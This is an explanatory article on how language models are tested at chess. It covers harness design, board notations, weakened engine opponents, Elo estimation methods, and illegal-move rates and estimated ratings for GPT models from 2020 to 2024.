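# Language models playing chess: illegal move rates and estimated playing strength

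## How does a language model play a game of chess?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Chess moves have a standard written form, so someone can play against the model by giving it the moves so far and having it reply with a move. Testers have played language models against chess programs since the early GPT models, and have reported ratings from about the level of a player who moves at random to over 2,000.

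Until 2023, machines that played chess well had been designed for chess. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes how, that September, people found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could play within days of its release by OpenAI. The model was meant for writing English, but it beat Carlini, a casual player. Chess has since become a common test for language models, partly because its rules are exact, a program can check every move, and models can be compared with millions of rated human players. Most games also soon reach positions that nobody has played before, so a model can't rely on memorised moves alone.

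### One turn

The model itself has no board. A program, which testers often call a harness, keeps the official position and passes messages between the model and its opponent. Suppose White has moved the king's pawn two squares, Black has replied with the c-pawn, White has brought out a knight, and the model has Black. The turn then goes roughly as *A Harness for LLM Chess* (2026), a post on the chess site Lichess, describes it:

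1. The harness writes a prompt that contains the position, the moves so far, or both, and asks for a move.
2. The model returns text, which may be a bare move or several paragraphs of analysis.
3. The harness looks for a move in that text. The Lichess post has the model write under two headings, "Reasoning" and "Move", so that the program need not guess which of several candidate moves is the final one.
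4. The harness checks the move against the rules, using a ready-made software library.
5. If the move is legal, the harness plays it on its own board and hands the new position to the opponent, whose reply starts the next turn.

One move by one side is a ply, and two plies make a full move.

The model's answer can fail at step 3 or step 4. An answer is malformed if the harness cannot read it as a chess move, such as a comment on the Sicilian Defence or a pawn promotion that does not name the new piece. If the model returns "Ra6" when a pawn on a7 blocks the rook, the harness can read the move, but it is illegal. Some testers then let the model try again, and others end the game.

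A turn can also take several exchanges. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tells the model that it is a professional player with the black pieces and gives it three commands, which return the board, list the legal moves, and make a move. In the sample turn, the model requests the board, then the list, and then advances its king's pawn two squares. The model has up to ten exchanges per turn, with three attempts at a valid command in each, and starts each turn with no record of the earlier moves. The Lichess post instead keeps one conversation per model for the whole game, so a plan from move 8 is still in the model's input at move 12.

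The test protocol sets what the tester shows the model, how the harness parses the answer, what happens after an illegal move, and who the opponent is. Two testers can run the same model under quite different protocols and publish both results as its chess rating.

### Writing the position down

Here is the example position, after White's second move, in the three notations that testers use most.

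| Notation | The example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| PGN, with moves in SAN | `1. e4 c5 2. Nf3` | The board, which the reader has to rebuild by replaying the moves |
| UCI moves | `e2e4 c7c5 g1f3` | The board, and also which piece moves and whether it captures |
| FEN | `rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2` | The earlier moves and positions |

PGN, or Portable Game Notation, is the usual file format for whole games. A PGN file opens with header lines for the players, their ratings and the result, and then lists the moves in Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN), which gives the piece's letter (omitted for pawns) and the square it goes to. SAN is short because it relies on the reader knowing the position. *PGN-Standard* (Edwards, 1994) gives an example in which White has knights on c3 and g1. If both can go to e2, the writer must put "Nce2" or "Nge2" to show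 which one moves. But if a black bishop pins the c3 knight against the white king, that knight cannot legally move, and the correct text for the other one is "Ne2". A player therefore has to work out which moves are legal to write SAN correctly.

The same standard allows illegal moves in the commentary of a PGN file but not in its move list, so a tester who saves only the move list loses the record of every illegal attempt.

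UCI, the Universal Chess Interface, is the protocol that chess engines and other chess software use to exchange messages. A move in UCI notation gives only the starting square and the destination, plus a letter for the new piece when a pawn promotes. For example, `e7e8q` promotes a pawn to a queen, and `e1g1` is White castling kingside.

FEN, or Forsyth–Edwards Notation, describes a single position in six fields. The first field lists the contents of the board from Black's back rank to White's, with uppercase letters for white pieces, lowercase letters for black pieces, and digits for consecutive empty squares. The other five fields give the side to move (`b`), the remaining castling rights (`KQkq`, all four), the square behind a pawn that has just advanced two squares (`-`, none here), the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move, and the full-move number. A FEN line does not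 show whether the same position has occurred before, which matters for draws by repetition.

Testers may also simply draw the board:

```
r n b q k b n r
p p . p p p p p
. . . . . . . .
. . p . . . . .
. . . . P . . .
. . . . . N . .
P P P P . P P P
R N B Q K B . R
```

A drawing of the board is the easiest form for a human to read, but it omits the most information. For example, it doesn't show whether a king has moved and returned to its square, after which it may no longer castle. Kolasani and colleagues use a drawing made of chess symbols by default, but they switched to FEN when they removed the command that lists legal moves, because the model would otherwise have had no way to know about castling rights.

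A complete move list contains all of this information, but only implicitly. The Lichess post fairly compares playing from a transcript to blindfold chess, because an illegal move in that setting may come from losing track of where a piece is rather than from confusion about how it moves.

### Completion, chat and reasoning models

The prompt depends on the kind of model. A completion model continues the text it receives, so the tester gives it the beginning of a game record and takes the next few characters as its move. Carlini's prompt was a PGN header for a game between Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800, followed by the moves so far. After `1. e4`, the model continued with `e5`. A small program translated between this text and UCI, the protocol chess engines use, so that the model could play on Lichess.

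A chat model is further trained to answer messages in a conversation, so the tester has to instruct it to play and then find the move in its reply.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Companies say little about how they build such models, so Kolasani and colleagues count a model as a reasoning model if its developer advertises it as "reasoning" or "thinking". In their games, GPT-4 Turbo, a chat model, produced about 6 tokens per move (a token is a word or a fragment of one), while OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, at its high-effort setting, produced about 5,700.

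Some models can be used in more than one way. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct to follow instructions, but Carlini used it only to continue text. *LLM CHESS* tests Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet both with and without its thinking mode.

### Why an engine cannot break the rules

A chess engine works differently. The protocol specification *UCI (=universal chess interface)* states that the interface always sends the engine the current position before asking for a search. The engine generates the legal moves in that position, of which there are 20 at the start of the game. According to the FAQ for Stockfish, the best-known engine, the program then goes through the opponent's replies to each move, gives the resulting positions a numerical score, and picks the move that does best against the best reply. It repeats this search one ply deeper each time, discarding unpromising lines.

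A chess engine chooses its move from a list of legal moves, so a bad evaluation can make it play a terrible move but never an illegal one. This guarantee depends on the input. Stockfish assumes that the FEN it receives is correct, and an impossible position can crash it.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, using a vocabulary that can spell any text. Every possible continuation has some probability, and no step checks moves against the rules of chess. Training on game records can make illegal moves very rare, but not impossible. Carlini encountered an odd example when a colleague playing against the model castled kingside, which SAN writes as "O-O". The text sent to the model ended there without a space, and the model continued with "-O", which changed the colleague's move to queenside castling, "O-O-O". Carlini fixed this by adding a space in that one situation.

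### The usual opponents

Testers weaken Stockfish because at full strength it would beat every language model they have rated by this method, and a player who loses every game gets no useful rating. Stockfish's *UCI & Commands* page lists an option for setting a target Elo rating between 1320 and 3190, on the scale of the computer-chess rating list CCRL. A separate skill setting, from 0 to 20, makes the engine occasionally choose an inferior move.

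Even an opponent rated 1320 is too strong for many language models. Komodo Dragon, another engine, has 25 skill levels that start much lower. Kolasani and colleagues put level 1 at about 250 on the chess.com scale and add 125 points for each further level.

A weakened engine does not play like a weak human. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested how often 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to a fixed search depth, chose the move that a human had played. The stronger versions matched human moves more often for players at almost every level, including beginners. The paper also introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks trained on Lichess games, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network picks the move that a human in its band would most likely make, without any search, and was most accurate near the band it had trained on.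 *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single model. Maia is a more natural opponent than a weakened engine for testing how a language model would fare against people.

The weakest player is the random mover, a program that picks uniformly among the legal moves. It never breaks a rule, even though it doesn't evaluate how good a move is.

### What an Elo rating means

An Elo rating measures playing strength. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. Players with equal ratings are expected to score equally, and a player rated 200 points higher is expected to score about 75% of the available points. Because only differences between ratings are meaningful, the Stockfish developers point out that at least one player's rating must be fixed as an anchor before the others can be calculated,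 and that ratings from groups with different anchors cannot be compared.

Some reference points come from Kolasani and colleagues, for chess.com, and from McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, for Lichess as it stood in 2020:

| Player | Rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random mover | −122 | chess.com, by way of Dragon |
| Dragon, level 1 | 250 | chess.com (estimate) |
| Average user | 611 | chess.com |
| Dragon, level 10 | 1375 | chess.com (estimate) |
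| Magnus Carlsen | 2839 | chess.com |
| Average player | 1525 | Lichess |
| Player at the threshold of the top 10% | 2000 | Lichess |

The average chess.com rating is more than 900 points below the average Lichess rating, but the two sites' ratings are not on the same scale, because the sites start from different conventions and have different populations. If the scale were the same, the average chess.com user would score about one point in 200 games against the average Lichess player, which is implausible. A language model "rated 1500" could therefore be an ordinary amateur or a rather good one, depending on which site's scale is used.

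### Two failures in one number

The computer-chess wiki page *Playing Strength* defines its subject as the ability to win against other players. This definition works well for engines, since an engine that loses has almost always played worse moves. The page also reports programmer Tord Romstad's observation that practical strength depends mainly on a player's worst moves. If the tester scores an illegal move as a loss, such a move is worse than any blunder, and a language model can make one even in a winning position.

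A model's score in *LLM CHESS* can depend heavily on whether it returns valid commands and legal moves. Two of the models each played 30 games against an opponent that moves at random. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, won 7, drew 5 and lost 18, for a score of 32%. It lost all 18 by failing to return a valid command or a legal move within the attempts allowed, and none by checkmate, so the low score does not show that it plays worse chess than a random mover. GPT-4o, a chat model, had no such failures and scored 48%. It won 1 game, lost 2 and drew 27, most of them by moving pieces without making progress until the game reached the 100-move limit.

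GPT-4o has the clearly better score and would also have the higher Elo rating if it were calculated from these results, but DeepSeek-R1 leads seven to one in checkmates. A game's result depends on both how well a model follows the rules and how well it plays, and a rating based only on results cannot separate the two.

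## How is an Elo rating computed for a language model?

Arpad Elo developed the rating system in the early 1960s for human players. Their strength changes over the years, so chess federations update their ratings as results come in. A language model does not learn between games, so its strength stays the same as long as the tester keeps the same version and settings. Testers can therefore use all of its games to estimate a single rating from the results and the opponents' ratings.

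### The expected score

If the model has rating R and its opponent has rating Ri, the model's expected score in one game is

```
E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Ri − R) / 400))
```

With equal ratings the exponent is 0 and E is 1/2. If the model is 400 points stronger, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The formula is easier to read as odds, because E/(1 − E) equals 10^((R − Ri)/400), so every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Solving for the rating difference gives

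```
R − Ri = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))
```

A score of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, which corresponds to a rating difference of 191 points. That score can come from 75 wins and 25 losses, or from 50 wins and 50 draws.

For each game, federations add K × (S − E) to the player's rating, where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K sets the size of the step. Under the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, K is 40 for a new player, 20 for most others and 10 for a player who has reached 2400. Someone with K = 20 who beats an equal opponent gains 10 points. This method tracks a player's improvement, but after a few dozen games the rating still depends on the starting value and the order of the games. Testers of language models mostly use a FIDE performance rating, maximum likelihood or Glicko-2 instead.

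### Performance rating

A performance rating is the average rating of the opponents plus a value, dp, that FIDE lists for each percentage score. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) used this method for OpenAI's early models. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 38.48% in 369 games without illegal moves against Stockfish at several strengths, and Acher calculated a rating of 1743. FIDE's dp for 38% is −87, so the opponents' average rating was about 1830.

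FIDE's table does not come from the formula above. According to the encyclopedia article *Performance rating (chess)*, it comes from the normal distribution. The two agree closely for even matches and drift apart for lopsided ones:

| Score | dp in FIDE's table | Difference by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 72 | 70 |
| 75% | 193 | 191 |
| 90% | 366 | 382 |
| 95% | 470 | 512 |
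| 99% | 677 | 798 |

Averaging the opponents' ratings causes a larger error. In the same article's example, a player scores 4 out of 5 against opponents rated 1851, 2457, 1989, 2379 and 2407. The five expected scores add up to 4 at a rating of 2551. FIDE's method adds the dp for 80%, which is 240, to the average opponent rating of 2217. The result is 2457, which is 94 points lower.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a model with a true rating of 1000 plays half its games against an engine rated 900 and half against one rated 2000. It should score 64% against the first and 0.3% against the second, or 32% overall. The average opponent rating is 1450 and dp for 32% is −133, so the model's performance rating is 1317. This is too high because the games against the stronger engine raise the average opponent rating by far more than they lower dp. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*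 acknowledges that rating each game separately would be more accurate, since averaging assumes a linear scale. It explains that the simpler system lets players check their own ratings, but this is no reason for a tester with a computer to average.

### Maximum likelihood

For any trial value of R, the formula gives a probability for each result. The maximum likelihood estimate is the R that makes the whole set of observed results most probable. With the opponents' ratings fixed, the calculus reduces to one condition:

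```
Σ (Si − Ei(R)) = 0
```

The model's expected total must equal its actual total. A higher R always raises the expected total, so at most one R can satisfy the condition. Kolasani and colleagues use this method for the models that play Dragon in *LLM CHESS*. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Record each game as a pair: the opponent's rating and the result (1, 0.5 or 0).
2. For a trial rating, compute the expected score in every game, add these up and subtract the sum from the actual total.
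3. Search for the rating at which that difference is zero, from 400 points below the weakest opponent to 400 points above the strongest.
4. At that rating, compute the Fisher information, `I = Σ Ei(1 − Ei) × (ln 10 / 400)²`, and from it the standard error, `SE = 1/√I`.
5. Add 35 points, because the model always has Black.
6. Report the result with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.96 × SE.

The Fisher information measures how sharply the likelihood peaks. A game adds to it in proportion to E(1 − E), where E is a player's expected score. It therefore adds the most when the players are evenly matched (E = 1/2) and almost nothing when one of them is nearly certain to win.

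The 35 points compensate for White's advantage of moving first. Kolasani and colleagues take the figure from an analysis in which White scored about 54% against equal opponents. In the Elo formula, a 54% score corresponds to 28 points and a 55% score to 35, but this discrepancy is much smaller than the other errors.

Anyone can repeat the calculation for OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort, the strongest model in these matches, because the paper lists its scores:

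| Dragon level | Assumed rating | Games | Actual score | Expected score at 723 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 33 | 81.8% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 375 | 33 | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 500 | 33 | 75.8% | 78.3% |
| 4 | 625 | 33 | 68.2% | 63.7% |
| 5 | 750 | 32 | 71.9% | 46.1% |
| 10 | 1375 | 33 | 3.0% | 2.3% |

The model scored 122.5 points in 197 games, the total expected of a player rated about 723. Adding the 35 points for playing Black gives the published rating of 758, with an interval of about ±65.

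The actual and expected scores match in total but not at each level. The score hardly falls from level 1 to level 5, although the formula predicts that it should halve. At levels 1, 2 and 5, the gap between actual and expected score is nearly three times the typical chance deviation. The level 1 games alone would give o3 a rating of 546 and the level 5 games 948, both well outside the interval. The interval accounts only for chance in the results. It is valid only if the ratings assumed for Dragon are right and the formula describes the player, and at least one of those assumptions looks wrong here.

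### How many games does a rating need?

Suppose a model plays 30 games against an opponent of known rating and scores 50%. Each game contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the sum is 7.5. Multiplying by (ln 10 / 400)², which is about 0.0000331, gives a Fisher information of 0.000249. The standard error is one over the square root of this, or 63 points, and the 95% interval is about ±124 points.

At a score of 90%, each game contributes only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the interval widens to about ±207 Elo points. Testers therefore learn most from opponents about as strong as the model, but they have to play some games first to find out how strong it is.

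The error shrinks with the square root of the number of games. It takes 120 even games to reach ±62, and about 186 to reach ±50. Comparing two models is harder because both ratings are uncertain. If each has played 30 even games, their ratings must differ by about 176 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 95% level. Many neighbouring models on a leaderboard are separated by much less than this.

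These figures treat every game as a win or a loss. Draws make results less variable, so the formula overstates the error for a model that draws often. If half of the 30 games are draws and the rest split evenly, the interval should be about ±88 instead of ±124.

The formula also assumes that the games are independent, which could fail badly if a model and an engine both played deterministically and repeated the same game 30 times. Kolasani and colleagues checked for repetition by playing 1,000 games between Dragon's levels 1 and 2, and found that game length and material varied a good deal. Acher prepared a set of openings to avoid repetition, but found that Stockfish varied its play enough without them.

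### Why a perfect score has no rating

A model that wins all 30 of its games has no finite maximum-likelihood rating. The expected score per game, E, is below 1 at every finite rating, so the expected total never reaches 30, and raising the trial rating R always makes the results slightly more probable. If a model loses every game, lowering R has the same effect. In both cases, the standard error grows without limit as R moves away from the opponent's rating.

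The search limits in *LLM CHESS* stop the trial rating from rising or falling without bound, but when they do, the search finds no solution. Against a single opponent, the limits also exclude any score above 91% or below 9%. OpenAI's o3-mini at low effort scored 10.6% against level 1, just above the lower cutoff.

Chess federations use conventions to handle perfect and zero scores. FIDE's table assigns a rating difference of 800 points to a perfect score, but notes that the true value is "necessarily indeterminate". FIDE disregards a score of zero in an unrated player's first event, and adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 when it calculates a first rating. The English Chess Federation adds one dummy draw. The resulting ratings can differ widely. For 30 straight wins against an opponent rated 250, the 800-point convention gives 1050, one added draw against an imaginary opponent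 also rated 250 gives 964, and two such draws give 847.

A perfect score supports a lower bound on a model's rating. A player who wins 90.5% of games and never draws wins 30 in a row about one time in 20, so 30 straight wins put a model at least 390 Elo points above its opponent with 95% confidence. Estimating how much stronger the model is requires games against an opponent that can beat it.

### Glicko-2 and its anchors

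In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, Glickman (2000) criticises Elo's system for treating all ratings as equally precise. Glicko-2 gives each player a rating, a rating deviation that measures the rating's uncertainty, and a volatility that measures how erratic the player's results are. Glickman explains in *GLICKO-BOOST* that when a player has a large deviation, new results typically change that player's rating a lot, while the opponents' ratings tend to change little.

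After a batch of games, the system updates the deviation φ and the rating μ on an internal scale. doc.surf's *glicko rating system* has the formulas:

```
φ' = 1 / √( 1/(φ² + σ'²) + 1/v )
μ' = μ + φ'² × Σ g(φj) × (sj − E(μ, μj, φj))
```

Here σ' is the new volatility and v is the variance that the rating would have from the new games alone. The factor g reduces the weight of a game against an opponent whose rating is uncertain. The sum is again actual minus expected score. If the opponents' ratings are known exactly, 1/v is the same Fisher information as before. Glicko-2 therefore resembles maximum likelihood combined with a starting guess. If volatility is negligible, 30 even games reduce the deviation from 350, the usual default, to about 62. The 95% interval is then ±122, almost the same as the ±124 above.

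The public leaderboard ChessBench LLM uses this system. Models play each other as well as a few anchors, whose ratings never change. On ChessBench LLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, as it stood in mid-November 2026, the anchors were these:

| Anchor | Fixed rating |
|---|---|
| Eubos | 2357 |
| Maia-1900 | 1816 |
| Maia-1100 | 1628 |
| Random mover | 400 |

Eubos is an engine that searches, and the site gives it 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. Its rating and those of the two Maia networks come from thousands of games on Lichess. The site chose 400 as a convention because Lichess ratings go no lower.

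Many of the models are rated between the random mover, at 400, and Maia-1100, at 1628, with no anchor in between. A model at 1000 should score about 97% against the random mover and 3% against Maia-1100, so a game against either gives only about a tenth as much information as an even game. Its rating therefore depends mostly on games against other models, whose ratings are uncertain too. The site sets no minimum rating, so that weak models do not all end up at the same value, and some ratings are negative. Negative ratings are valid because only differences between ratings have meaning, but the gap between a weak model and an ordinary human player depends heavily on the 400 assigned to the random mover.

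The starting guess matters most for models with few games. The top-rated model had played thirteen games, and its interval ran from 2038 to 2449. Four entries that had lost all their games, between one and five each, were rated exactly −48. Another was rated 2101 after losing its only game. New players nominally start at 1500, and a loss cannot raise a rating by 600 points, so the site must start some entries elsewhere, perhaps near the rating of a related model. ChessBench LLM greys out such preliminary ratings, which are too unreliable to use.

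### Different scales

A rating has the scale of the opponents it comes from. Four scales appear in work on language models:

| Scale | Who plays | Feature that matters for models |
|---|---|---|
| FIDE | People in registered tournaments, with at least 60 to 120 minutes each | FIDE publishes no rating below 1400 |
| Lichess | People and bots online | The lowest possible rating is 400 |
| chess.com | People online | The ratings of Dragon's levels refer to it |
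| CCRL | Engines against other engines | Stockfish's rating setting refers to it |

The scale of an Elo rating depends on the opponents' ratings, not on the formula. Acher used FIDE's table, but the opponents were versions of Stockfish with estimated engine ratings, so the result is not an ordinary FIDE rating. Acher first took an overall estimate of 1750 to mean the top 30% of Lichess blitz players, then changed this to the top 15% after a reader pointed out that Lichess ratings run higher than FIDE ratings.

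Converting a rating from one scale to another takes more than adding or subtracting a fixed number. ChessBench LLM estimates FIDE ratings from a survey by the website ChessGoals, which covers Lichess Classical ratings from 1715 to 2500. A Lichess rating of 1740 becomes about 1468, a drop of 272 points, while 2243 becomes about 2132, a drop of 111. ChessBench LLM gives no FIDE estimate for ratings outside the surveyed range, which excludes most of the models on its leaderboard. The conversion is based on human players, and a language model with the same Lichess rating might not do equally well in FIDE tournaments.

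The same player can have very different ratings on different scales. *LLM CHESS* rates a random mover at −122, based on 1,000 games against each of Dragon's levels 1 to 4, while ChessBench LLM assigns it 400. A model that plays exactly like a random mover would have ratings 522 points apart on the two scales. Wizwand's *Chess Playing on Maia 1100* lists the Maia-1100 network at 1979 in another benchmark, 351 points above its fixed rating on ChessBench LLM.

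### How reliable are the engines' ratings?

Maximum likelihood estimation treats each opponent's rating as exact, so any error in an engine's assigned rating carries over to the model's rating. If every engine's rating is 200 points too high, the model's rating will also be 200 points too high, however many games it plays.

Stockfish's Elo labels come from tournaments between its own weakened versions. In a change note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019), a developer describes calibrating them in games with 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds per move, using one engine rated about 2000 on CCRL as the anchor. The developer calls the anchoring "a bit weak" because two reference engines finished 200 points apart in the tournament but are 300 points apart on CCRL. Stockfish has since switched to calibration games with 120 seconds plus 1 second per move.

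An engine's rating holds only under conditions similar to those in which it was calibrated. Acher found it easy to go wrong by combining a target rating with a depth limit and one second per move, because the engine's strength then depends on the computer and its workload. Acher switched to Stockfish's skill levels and took their ratings from estimates in a developer discussion. Those estimates apply to a particular version of the engine.

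Dragon is less sensitive to hardware. Its publisher, Komodo Chess, states that below full strength the engine's play should not depend on the computer's speed, though running it on more processor threads adds about 20 points with two threads and 80 with sixteen. *LLM CHESS* uses the publisher's ratings for the skill levels. These ratings apply to quick games of about ten minutes per side, and would be a few hundred points lower against players who treat the games like serious tournament play. For the later release described in Komodo Chess' *Dragon 3.3*, the developers replaced the skill levels with Elo values meant to match FIDE or chess.com rapid ratings.

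Most of the *LLM CHESS* matches were played at the low end of Dragon's scale, which is its most doubtful part. Kaufman (2022), in *What level is a 300 rating?*, describes a student with a chess.com rapid rating of 320 who beat Dragon at every setting up to "Elo 1000" and lost only at 1100. Kaufman, who co-developed Dragon, says the low ratings are hard to get right. In the same thread, the programmer Uri Blass reports one game in which full-strength Dragon, playing without its queen and both rooks, beat the "Elo 1000" setting. Blass later suspected a mistake in the settings because higher ones did not seem to play better.

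Kaufman's student played a later version of Dragon than *LLM CHESS* used, so the comparison is only approximate. But if the low levels in the earlier version were also weaker than labeled, and closer together in strength, this would help explain why o3 scored about as well against level 5 as against level 2. It would also mean that 758 is too high a rating on the chess.com scale.

Weakened engines also make different mistakes from people. Kaufman writes in *Komodo Dragon 2.6 Released* that below about 1500 Dragon's weakness comes mainly from randomness, and above that mainly from a shallower search. An opponent that errs at random will sometimes miss a blunder that a person would punish, and it doesn't learn that a model keeps making the same mistake. ChessBench LLM predicts that language models would do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at exploiting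 systematic weaknesses. This is plausible, but testing it would take rated games against people.

### One number per player

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so it assumes that a single number per player determines the expected score against every opponent, regardless of style. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B is rated 200 points above C, then A's expected score against C is 91%. Real players fit this assumption only approximately. Glicko-2 makes the same assumption, but also tracks how uncertain and changeable each player's rating is.

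The assumption is more doubtful for a language model, which can lose for reasons unrelated to the opponent's moves. Kolasani and colleagues count a game against Dragon as lost if the model fails to answer in time. Suppose a strong model times out in one game out of ten. Its score cannot rise above 90%, but the expected score under the formula approaches 100% as opponents get weaker, so its estimated rating falls. Timeouts may have lowered o3's scores at the lowest levels, and forfeits for illegal moves can break the assumption for the same reason.

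## How strong and how rule-abiding were the GPT models of 2020 to 2024?

### GPT-2 trained on game records

The GPT models of 2020 needed extra training to play chess at all. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on text from web pages, and researchers then fine-tuned it, continuing its training on chess texts. In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) used a version with 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained it on 2.8 million games in PGN, mostly by players rated above 2000, without giving it a board or the rules.

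The model learned what chess games look like better than it learned the rules. It produced well-known openings such as the English and the Slav, and its games were about as long as real ones. But in one sample game in the paper, the moves follow the Sicilian Defence for eight moves, and then White plays Rxe6+, although neither white rook can reach e6. By move 18, White plays "axa4+", which is illegal because a pawn cannot capture on its own file.

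Noever and colleagues report that about 10% of the model's moves were illegal, and they used a chess library to filter these out when people played against it. They also report that 2 to 8% of the generated games failed, which must mean something narrower than containing an illegal move. If a tenth of all moves were illegal, fewer than one in a thousand games of average length (67 moves) would have none. The paper does not measure playing strength. The rating of 2637 it mentions appears to come from the headers that the model wrote for its own games.

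Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, tested the model against Stockfish's lowest skill level, which they rate at about 1300. It lost every game by making more than five illegal moves in a row, at which point their protocol ended the game. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of being illegal, six in a row would happen about once in a million turns. The model must therefore have made illegal moves much more than 10% of the time in these games, or got stuck in particular positions. Junkin and Nathanson blame short training, an unmodified tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and an unstable training run.

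### The reports of September 2023

OpenAI's later models could attempt chess without fine-tuning, but at first they played badly. Acher recalls in *Debunking the Chessboard* that GPT-3 proposed many illegal moves, and that in the summer of 2023 ChatGPT with GPT-4 lost to the beginner level of Chessman Elite, a 1990s chess computer. Grant Slatton had tried GPT-4 with long instructions, board descriptions and step-by-step reasoning, but it still lost badly to an engine that searched one ply deep.

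On 18 September 2023, Slatton (2023) reported on Twitter that the new GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played at a rating of around 1800. Slatton based this on a handful of games, entering Stockfish's moves by hand. The model beat Stockfish level 4 on Lichess, which Slatton took to be rated 1700, and lost to level 5, which Slatton took to be 2000. It attempted no illegal moves. In the games it lost, it could often predict the Stockfish move that punished its mistake, so Slatton suggested that even a small amount of search might lift it above 2000.

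A larger test, reported soon after in the same thread, had GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. About 8,000 moves were tested, 99.7% of them legal, and the longest game lasted 147 moves. Adam Karvonen probably ran this test. *Rauno's Shortform* credits him with publishing code for testing language models at chess, and with finding that many of GPT-4's losses to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct came from illegal moves.

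A legal move rate of 99.7% still means about 24 illegal moves in 8,000, which could affect up to 13% of games if those 8,000 moves were spread over 180 games. At that rate, someone who plays five games has about an even chance of seeing no illegal moves, so some people could report that the model never broke a rule while others kept running into illegal moves.

### Acher's 878 games

Acher set out to reproduce these reports with an automated test and a budget of $100. *Debunking the Chessboard* covers two OpenAI completion models, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and the older text-davinci-003, and two chat models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo.

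Acher gave the completion models a PGN header for an imaginary world championship game in which Magnus Carlsen (rated 2885) beats Ian Nepomniachtchi (rated 2812), followed by the moves so far. The chat models tended to answer this kind of prompt with explanations instead of moves, so Acher told them to play as a top grandmaster and sent each move as a separate message. In Acher's example, all the moves, including the model's own, are labeled as the user's.

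Most games used temperature 0, a setting at which the model nearly always produces the most probable token. Acher limited answers to five or six tokens. The opponents were a program that played random moves and Stockfish 16 at several skill levels, with estimated ratings from 1300 to 2000. The models got no second attempt after an illegal or malformed answer, and such games count as losses in the ratings below.

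| Model | Games against Stockfish | Games with a failed answer | Failed answers per move | Rating, all games | Games against random mover | Games with a failed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 439 | 16% | 0.30% | 1696 | 61 | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 32% | 0.66% | 1305 | 85 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30 | 93% | not given | none | 23 | 74% |
| text-davinci-003 | 52 | 98% | about 8% | none | 21 | 100% |

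Failed answers here include illegal moves and malformed answers. The 8% for text-davinci-003 is estimated from all 73 of its games, which averaged 12 moves. The table leaves out 73 games that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played from random openings.

Text-davinci-003 failed about once every 12 moves, little better than the fine-tuned GPT-2 of 2020. Its failures were nearly always well-formed moves that were illegal in the position. It finished only one game without a failure, a 16-move loss to Stockfish.

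GPT-3.5-turbo failed to complete 28 of its 30 games against Stockfish and lost the other two. It also played 23 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. It won the six in which it kept to the rules and broke them in the other 17. Counting those 17 as losses, it scored 26% against one of the weakest opponents possible.

GPT-4 could play games of up to 128 moves, but about one in three games ended because it gave an answer that was not a legal move. Against Stockfish, 29 of the 30 failures were illegal moves, and the other was the text "Checkmate!". Twelve of the illegal moves were king moves, which suggests that GPT-4 had trouble tracking which squares enemy pieces attacked, although Acher does not say why each move was illegal. Against the random mover, eight of GPT-4's 26 failures were a move number without a move.

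When GPT-4 followed the rules, it beat the random mover almost every time, scoring 58.5 points from 59 games. Against Stockfish it scored only 4.5 points from 94 games. Acher estimates its rating at 1305 if the failed games count as losses and 1371 if they are excluded. Because GPT-4 scored so few points against Stockfish, these estimates have a chance error of roughly ±165, which is still too small to explain why it rates about 390 points below GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

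Acher estimated GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating at 1750 ± 50. This is higher than the 1696 in the table because Acher thought it fairer to use the games at temperature 0, which give 1742. The ±50 is a judgement, not a calculated confidence interval. Chance alone would account for about ±40 over that many games, so ±50 leaves little room for errors in the ratings of weakened Stockfish.

### What GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct got wrong

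Acher lists every failed answer, so it is possible to sort them by type:

| Answer | Against Stockfish (439 games) | Against random mover (61 games) | Stockfish after a random opening (73 games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1-0" or "1-" | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Promotion with no piece named | 6 | 13 | 0 |
| Start of a comment | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Illegal move | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 70 | 16 | 2 |

In a PGN file, "1-0" after the moves means that White won. The model output "1-0" in full 49 times, and it was playing Black in 48 of those games. Acher had Stockfish evaluate the 48 positions. White had a forced checkmate in 19 and a large advantage in 25, and the other 4 were unclear.

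These answers look like resignations, and a human player would have been right to resign in most of the positions. A good text predictor should also produce them, because strong players usually resign lost games, so in game records a result often follows a hopeless position. Acher considers the answers an accident of text completion, but the assessment of the position accurate.

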